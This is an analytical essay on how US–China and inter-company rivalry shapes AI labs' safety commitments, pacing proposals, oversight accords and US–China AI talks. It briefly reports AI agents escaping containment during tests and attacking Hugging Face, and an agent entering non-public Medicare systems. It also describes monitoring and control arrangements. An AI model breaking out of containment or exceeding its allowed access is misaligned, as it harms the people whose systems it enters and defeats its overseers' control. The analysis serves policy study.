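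Studies of rallies follow one country from week to week, while Bak and colleagues compared countries that had rivals with those that did not, and these may differ in other ways. A shaky government may keep a foreign quarrel going to distract its critics, in which case unrest would be a cause of the rivalry as well as a result. Their finding is a good reason to doubt that rivalry calms domestic politics, but it is weaker evidence that ending a rivalry would calm them.

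### Unity is not restraint

A group is cohesive if its members cooperate and stay loyal to each other. Its leader is restrained if someone inside or outside the group can stop the leader from doing something. A group can become more cohesive without its leader becoming less restrained. In a related finding, Balcells, Tellez and Villamil (2023) saw signs of stronger national feeling in Spain after the invasion of Ukraine, but no matching rise in support for political leaders.

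Often, though, the process that produces unity also weakens restraint. An outside threat might bring parties together partly because the opposition stops criticising the government and trusts it to handle the danger. An opposition that has stopped asking questions is less likely to discover that the president is using AI to monitor journalists.

Research on threats to territory supports this worry. In *Individual Level Expectations of Executive Authority under Territorial Threat*, Miller used surveys and found that people who feel such a threat are more likely to want a leader with few constraints. Miller argues that defending land requires a leader who can move troops quickly, so people come to see checks and balances as obstacles to their security. In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler argue that a standing threat to a country's land encourages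 it to concentrate power in the executive and keep a large army, which the executive can also use at home. They offer this as an explanation of why some democracies collapse.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the United States, since China is not about to invade and a competitor's better chatbot does not threaten American territory. Weeks (2014), in *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion*, compared attitudes in many countries. One measure she used was the number of land borders each country has, which a government can't easily change to suit its politics. She found that outside threats affected political attitudes strongly in non-democracies but weakly in democracies. On that evidence, the rivalry might protect Chinese leaders from criticism more than it protects American leaders. The evidence on civil liberties is also mixed. Experiments have not clearly shown that people facing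 a foreign threat give up liberties more readily when politicians of their own party ask them to.

A public united by a threat may fail to watch its leaders, but division is also dangerous because leaders may decide to coerce a divided public. Coser thought despotism was most likely when a group at war lacked solidarity, since its rulers then had to take by force what members would not give willingly. The repression that Bak and colleagues found in countries with lasting rivals fits this view.

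Outside danger can also strengthen restraints on rulers, for reasons that have little to do with unity. Between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, many European kings needed money for wars, and parliaments that could refuse taxes gained influence over how kings governed. This influence depended on the king needing money that his subjects could withhold. He had less reason to ask for it when there was no war, and his subjects could hardly refuse if an enemy was about to overrun the country. A government that depends on a few AI laboratories for its defence might similarly have to bargain with their owners or engineers, but ordinary citizens would have little to withhold if AI could do the work of soldiers and police.

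### Countries, companies and laboratories

Judging by these findings, continued rivalry with China will do little to reconcile Democrats and Republicans, although it may make both more willing to spend money on competing. A sudden shock, such as a Chinese cyberattack on the power grid, would probably increase support for the president for a few weeks or months. A president who wanted emergency powers over the laboratories' computers would have the best chance of getting them by asking during that period.

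The end of the rivalry would not necessarily divide the country, since the threat may have done little to unite it. It might even help to restrain the government, because voters who no longer felt in danger would have less reason to see courts and legislatures as obstacles. This is the opposite of what Sallust predicted, and it is less well supported than the prediction about continued rivalry, because none of the experiments removed a threat.

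Applying these findings to companies takes a much larger leap, because the studies looked at citizens, legislators and states, and none examined firms. A voter loses nothing by feeling a little warmer towards the other party, but a company that cooperates with a competitor may give up revenue, and competition law may forbid the agreement anyway. It is also unclear whether companies share an identity that a foreign rival could remind them of, as an enemy might remind Democrats and Republicans that they are all Americans.

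If Stein's conditions did apply to companies, the leading American ones would meet them poorly. They have little solidarity, since they compete for the same customers and researchers. The Chinese threat also affects them unevenly. A cheap Chinese model that writes good code hurts a company that sells coding tools more than one that earns its revenue from advertising. The theory would predict cooperation mainly on problems that joint action would help with, such as detecting foreign laboratories that copy American models. The companies might equally unite against a domestic regulator, using the Chinese threat as their argument. The agreements American AI companies have made with each other are better evidence of whether the threat unites them than any analogy with voters.

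The staff of one laboratory look more like the groups that Simmel and Coser had in mind. They have chosen to work together under the same leaders, a foreign competitor could threaten all their jobs, and they can respond by building a better model. If the theory is right, a strong rival should bring them closer together and make them less patient with colleagues who hold things up. A safety researcher who asks for two more months of testing might seem to want the other side to win, and Simmel's point about driving out those who will not come to terms would then apply to her.

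But employees can resign and join a competitor, an option that citizens at war usually lack. Some feel more loyalty to their profession than to their employer, and some come from China, so talk of a Chinese enemy could divide a laboratory instead of uniting it. We cannot tell from research on voters whether the threat would do more to unite employees or to divide them. A fair test would be to count how often employees of one laboratory object to a planned release in the weeks before and after a strong Chinese model appears, and how often their managers act on the objections.

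## How competition shapes what AI companies do about safety

Several of the safety policies published by AI companies deal openly with competitors. When a company makes its precautions depend on what others do, that is fairly good evidence that rivals affect its decisions, because a company has little reason to advertise that competition has made it less careful.

### Promises that depend on other developers

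A company's safety framework lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the policy, Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards for them, whatever other companies did.

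Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, explains the change with much the same reasoning as the race models, and adds that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

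Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because of what competitors might do, before any of them had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

The difference between the precautions Anthropic recommends for every developer and those it plans to take itself is largest for AI that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such AI make a strong case that even a powerful state could not steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models for harmful tendencies, and have an outside expert review its reports. These precautions are substantial, but the company could take all of them and still be unable to stop a determined government from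 stealing the model. Competition may not be the whole reason for the difference, since nobody yet knows how to provide that level of security.

People who follow the policy closely disagree about how much changed. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the new version, which he had argued for inside Anthropic. He points out that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic had committed not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and has now abandoned that commitment. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not honour, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

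OpenAI had added an explicit exception in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism. The framework was still in force on 1 September 2026, although OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that a rewrite was under way.

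Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions do society much less good unless all the relevant developers take them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's change, because OpenAI can use it only after a competitor releases something dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic has also promised that it will try to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. If all three companies are waiting for one another, they could remain less careful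 than each would like to be.

These passages refer to other "developers" without distinguishing American from Chinese ones. A Chinese open-weight model could therefore trigger OpenAI's exception just as a Google model could. An American law could give Anthropic confidence about what OpenAI and Google were doing, but not about what Moonshot was doing.

### When OpenAI paused on its own

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of some unreleased models with their safeguards turned down. The models broke out of the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), they took 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

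OpenAI then gave up some speed without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused two weeks of training, put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, and stopped much of its hacking-related research until it could meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

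A simple race model would not predict this. An accident and OpenAI's finding that its coming model Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking outweighed the fear of falling behind, at least for some weeks. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act, since customers and regulators had just seen it lose control of its own agents. The delay to Astra itself was short. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and released it with stronger safeguards two days later.

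Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a reason for speed that has little to do with market share. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and Axios quotes his view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. The defensive argument would still partly apply if the rivalry with China ended, because criminals and runaway agents would remain a danger. Carelessness by other developers also strengthens the argument, and so can give a careful company a respectable reason to hurry.

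### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

On 28 July, shortly after the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading laboratories published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary, but does not call for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories write that "each company—and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

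*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, so some may have worried about how their employers or colleagues would react. But company leaders also supported the statement. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed it, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording.

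The most common objection in The AI Daily Brief's survey of reactions was that the signatories could simply stop. Supporters answered that a government can coordinate companies and countries in a way no laboratory can. Both sides have a point. No employee can bind a competitor, but chief executives and chief scientists could have proposed a date or a set of criteria, and the statement contains neither. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller laboratory, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

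Amodei went further on 12 September with his plan for pacing. He thought the situation had changed because AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what badly controlled agents could do. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. In 2023 he had thought a pause would achieve little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He now argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

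Anthropic adopted one part of the plan on its own by giving outside evaluators access. These "embedded evaluators" check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. They slow the company down only slightly, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI "will do the same" on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another competitor, also said he agreed. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports both replies. Only Altman's contained a commitment, and neither man offered to slow down by any particular amount. In a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supported pacing through joint action by laboratories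 and through government measures, and promised detailed proposals soon.

Slowing development, unlike using the evaluators, has to wait for other companies and governments. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China. Bauschard objects that "lead" is too vague to set that limit. China could be behind on the hardest mathematical problems and ahead in factories, robots or drones, and a small advantage on a leaderboard may disappear with the next release.

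On this account, Anthropic will not slow down much alone because it has American competitors, and China limits how much the American companies could slow down together.

### What Anthropic did in November

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also restrict the use of AI to build its own successors and pace frontier development in general. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and an accord announced by the White House had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

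The restriction on AI building its own successors would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to help develop future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and is also delaying one large training run by six weeks.

Lifland estimates that applying a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement in a model from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Applying Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. All these estimates are the middle of wide ranges.

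Anthropic's wait is thus between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait it recommends for everyone. The difference is only a rough guide to how much delay the company will accept while its competitors are free to carry on, because Anthropic might have started with a short trial anyway.

Amodei's treatment of China also shifted from September, when he held that competition with China limited how long a slowdown could last. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes him as arguing in the sequel that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He therefore no longer treats competition with China as a reason to avoid modest precautions, though it remains one of his reasons for rejecting a pause.

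### What competitors prevent evaluators from reporting

Anthropic's cooperation with an outside assessor has already shown one way competition limits openness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent about eleven weeks from mid-August studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to develop them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Amodei published his call for a slower pace in the middle of this study. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it access and free use of their models.

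Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such a redaction can be a safety precaution as well as a way to protect a business, since publishing research methods might speed up every developer, including less careful ones. But readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot see much of the evidence behind it. METR reduced this problem by reserving the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

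In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm needs to learn quickly whether its competitor has sped up, but not how. For an agreement on pacing, it may therefore be enough for an evaluator to report that a company has kept to the agreed limit, without revealing its research methods. This would work less well between the United States and China, because Beijing would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit that could not show its evidence.

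METR's finding also bears on Anthropic's policy. One way to reach the policy's threshold for automated research is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly due in large part to automation. METR's estimate comes close to this but does not settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. Anthropic's definition covers progress in general, not only well-specified tasks, and it compares the present rate with the rate before AI contributed much to the research, whereas METR compared it with the year before. If Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold, its competitors will matter a great deal, because its plan for that situation is where it falls furthest short of what it recommends for the industry.

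### Does good practice spread?

Amodei believes competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". A company develops a safety method or adopts a responsible practice, and others copy it because it works or because they would look bad without it. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit joined because of such a practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

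This account comes from an executive whose company benefits from being seen as responsible, and the public evidence for it is mixed. The strongest support comes from the safety frameworks. OpenAI published its first framework about three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so competition for staff may have had little to do with it. Altman's promise on evaluators is clearer evidence, since he responded to a named competitor within hours, though OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face incident.

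AI companies' safety policies can become more alike without becoming stricter, and companies may copy weaker promises as readily as stronger ones. By February 2026, when Anthropic made its most demanding precautions depend on what other developers did, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made part of their own frameworks conditional in a similar way. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic copied them, and according to Karnofsky, Anthropic had reserved a similar right from the beginning.

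Mowshowitz doubts the recruiting story for another reason. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise whichever practice the company is proud of, and the employer they turned down may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei himself concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is that the strategy as a whole is a bad trade-off if the standard at the "top" is still far too low, because it makes everyone race towards superintelligence as well as towards that standard.

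The mechanism also depends on what recruits can see and how badly companies need them. It could spread published policies more easily than careful conduct inside a laboratory, and it should weaken as AI takes over more of the research. It probably also has less effect between American and Chinese companies, because a laboratory in Beijing loses few candidates to Anthropic over safety.

A Chinese company has nevertheless taken at least one precaution that made its model less capable. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The precaution suits an open-weight model because users can remove its refusals more easily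 than they can teach it what was left out of its training.

Moonshot was behind the American leaders and had a strong reason to seek every point it could get, but it still gave up some capability. The model went on to lead the open-weight field. This is weak evidence against the claim that a trailing foreign developer has to abandon safeguards to compete. The precaution lowered the model's score by less than ten points in one area of skill, and the previous Kimi model had scored only 33% on the same test, so the new model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot may also have been thinking of its foreign customers. In July, The AI Daily Brief noted talk in Washington of banning Chinese open models, and a company that feared such a ban would have had good reason to make its next release look less threatening. If so, the rivalry encouraged the precaution through fear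 of losing a market rather than fear of an accident.

### A common opponent

If the Chinese threat united American companies, we would expect them to share what they know about Chinese copying of their models. Their public statements are weak evidence that they do. Anthropic asked the government in May to make this kind of sharing easier, and OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September report on how the company disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. These statements show that the two companies face the same opponent, but not that they are working together against it.

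The Chinese threat divided the companies on a related question, whether to restrict open-weight models. The AI Daily Brief reports that in July Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-weight AI. Nearly every major technology company signed, including OpenAI after a short delay, but Anthropic did not. Amodei explained that Anthropic had never wanted to ban open models. He wanted compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, in addition to the measures against China that Anthropic already favoured. Companies that sell chips or cloud services can profit from Chinese open models, while a company that depends on selling access to its own model loses customers to them. The companies' largest show of unity was therefore against possible restrictions from Washington, not against China.

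### Whom a slower race would benefit

The companies that want to slow the AI race are the ones leading it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. The company was also preparing to go public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf wants regulation, but not self-regulation by the industry. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects a different commercial motive, since spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best way to attract investors. After the July statement, the policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous that the two leading laboratories were asking for limits on the whole sector.

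A uniform slowdown would help the leader. Suppose a competitor is four months behind. If every company halves its speed, the competitor needs eight months to reach the level the leader has today, so the leader can sell a superior product for twice as long. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

Other rules would have the opposite effect. A waiting period only for models well beyond the existing frontier would hold back the leader while others caught up. Anthropic also suggests in its policy that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. In his November essay, Amodei opposes any federal law that would broadly prevent states from setting stricter rules or weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause. An established company seeking protection would normally want both the limits on states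 and the weaker liability. The charge of self-interest is therefore stronger against some of Anthropic's proposals than against others. Even so, a rule that benefits Anthropic might reduce the risk of an accident.

Compulsory testing would probably burden open-weight models more than closed ones. The same test may be much harder for an open model to pass, because its developer cannot add safeguards or cut off dangerous users after release. If regulators kept the most capable open models off the market for that reason, the effect would be similar to that of African Futures and Innovation's proposal to end their release. Criminals would pose less danger, but there would be fewer alternatives to American suppliers. Hugging Face used one such alternative, the Chinese open model GLM 5.2, to help fight off OpenAI's agents.

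## How competition shapes what governments do about AI

Anthropic and OpenAI both want governments to help slow the race, but a government also has to consider foreign rivals. Officials could keep rules weak if they fear that stricter ones would make the country lose its lead. The same fear could make them stricter, because a model that is good at hacking looks more dangerous when a rival country might steal or copy it. Or the rivalry might have little effect on policy, and politicians might cite it to defend policies they already wanted.

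Officials' statements about China are weak evidence of their motives by themselves, because a sincere official and a cynical one can say the same thing. Their decisions are better evidence, especially when fear of China and another motive, such as an American company's profits, would lead to different choices.

### What American leaders said

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September 2026. Three days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The moratorium he rejected would go further than the slower pace Amodei had proposed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi cites Reuters for both men's remarks.

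Trump was blunter, telling reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On 26 September, the day after the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, ended a state visit to Washington, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes", among which he counts climate change, and said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". These remarks come from *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera report.

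Trump gave two reasons not to regulate AI, and only one involves China. The other, that the danger is a hoax, would apply even if no other country could build AI. Johnson's faith in self-regulation doesn't depend on China either. Rivalry matters most in Bessent's remark, because he accepted that laboratories should be accountable and then weighed that against the need to stay ahead.

### What the administration did

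At first the administration's actions matched its words. The Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that Trump began his second term by rescinding Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan called "Winning the Race", which promised to cut red tape.

Government oversight of AI grew in 2026, mostly through agreements with developers. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to voluntary testing under Biden. The centre checks for cybersecurity risks, possible misuse and other threats to national security,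 but officials do not block releases. The administration was also considering an executive order or legislation to formalise its oversight of high-risk systems.

The hacking skills of an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, alarmed Trump's technology advisers and prompted this oversight. Foreign rivalry probably added to the alarm, because Washington also worried that adversaries might turn such systems into weapons. A government that fears foreign hackers has good reason to learn what a model can do before they get hold of it. Criminal hackers would give it much the same reason even if China had no AI industry.

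On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control:

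1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. It watches for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks and tries to stop its models from breaking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
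4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually be appropriate but creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

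The accord calls for better controls but doesn't limit how fast anyone builds. In Gan's model, that combination helped comparatively little. A binding speed limit could have eased competition among the signatories, all of them American, but it would also have reduced their lead over China unless China slowed too.

Chip policy is a better test of whether the government means what it says about the race, because selling chips to China makes money for an American company but helps the rival. In May, Trump visited Xi in Beijing. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina, reports that the United States eased export controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, as the two governments tried to reduce tensions. The Next Web reported that Washington cleared ten Chinese buyers and capped sales to China at half of Nvidia's domestic sales.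 These decisions are easier to explain if the government treats the race as one interest among several, including trade and Nvidia's revenue, than if it believes that whoever wins with AI wins everything.

But in November the government tightened its controls. On the 16th the Commerce Department announced a rule on chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without importing hardware. Advanced chips now require a licence if the data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Chinese companies could still apply to buy H200s, although Bessent said they had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions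 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The rule threatens American chipmakers' sales, so it is hard to explain as a favour to industry. The obvious explanation is fear of China. Another is that allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia, which Beijing called groundless, had made lenient chip policy politically awkward at home.

The November chip rule is legally binding, whereas the September accord relies on American companies to police themselves. A government worried about its lead would plausibly impose binding rules on chip sellers and spare its own developers, but one that simply disliked regulating AI companies would also have preferred a voluntary accord. The chip rule is therefore fairly good evidence that rivalry affects policy, while the accord's weakness could be due to either motive.

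### Promises and reluctance in China

China's leaders speak more readily about rules. On 3 November the national economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

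Although an essay doesn't commit any ministry to act and a promise to legislate leaves the law's contents open, some practical work supports these statements. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said their results resembled his company's.

Concern about extreme risks has not led Chinese advisers to support a slowdown. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, describes a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman each published an essay on the pace of development. Gao Wen, who directs a large laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than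 a few chief executives. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with technical innovation.

Gao did allow for restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Amodei's proposal to wait before letting a model help build its successors addresses a related danger, so the two may disagree more about whether to slow the whole field than about which systems to restrict. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who moderated the discussion, said a difficulty with Gao's approach was that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. If so, a regulator that waited to identify a dangerous system might act too late.

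Rivalry also gives China a reason to object, since a uniform slowdown favours the leader. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, said that when you are ahead and staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American proposals by criticising "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition". But Gao and Gong mostly argued for the benefits of development, which a country with no rival might value just as much.

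### A channel between the two governments

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. After Trump returned to office, the planned second round did not take place, according to Fudan University's CGAIG, a Chinese research centre. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China saw the Geneva talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the Americans focused on security and AI's risks.

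The talks resumed in 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) agree on these points. But *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

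Trump then ruled out closer cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on 26 September. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he was still refusing. Bessent was more positive in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

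Some on the Chinese side wanted firmer rules for the incident channel. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites people involved in the negotiations. It proposes that the two governments first agree what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for other countries to have more say.

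Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. As of 17 November, though, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out these gaps and cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, a technical accident could look like an attack.

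The speed of a channel between governments also depends on how quickly companies give them information. In June an OpenAI agent entered parts of an Australian Medicare data service that were not open to the public. The government of Australia, an American ally, did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a company took three months to tell Washington about a similar break-in at a Chinese ministry, a direct line to Beijing would be of little use in the meantime.

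#### What came out of Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, they agreed that some safeguards were desirable. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulations that would control or suppress AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports both remarks. Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

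The most specific result concerned war. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But his descriptions varied. He said once that people would be involved in "any military decisions" and another time that no "major military operation" could begin without them. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might let the drone choose once a person had approved the operation. Bessent also did not say how either country would check the other's compliance.

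It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue that month. Five days after the presidents met, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round for November. Gilad Abiri's article suggests that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from warning each other about accidents to preventing them.

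### Whether rivalry created the channel or limited it

Rivals especially need such a channel because each may suspect the other of an attack. Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In that sense, the rivalry helped create the channel. But the rivalry was just as real in 2025, when no talks took place, so it cannot explain why the channel came in September 2026. By then, AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests, and Trump and Xi were meeting regularly to improve trade relations. Either change could have revived the talks.

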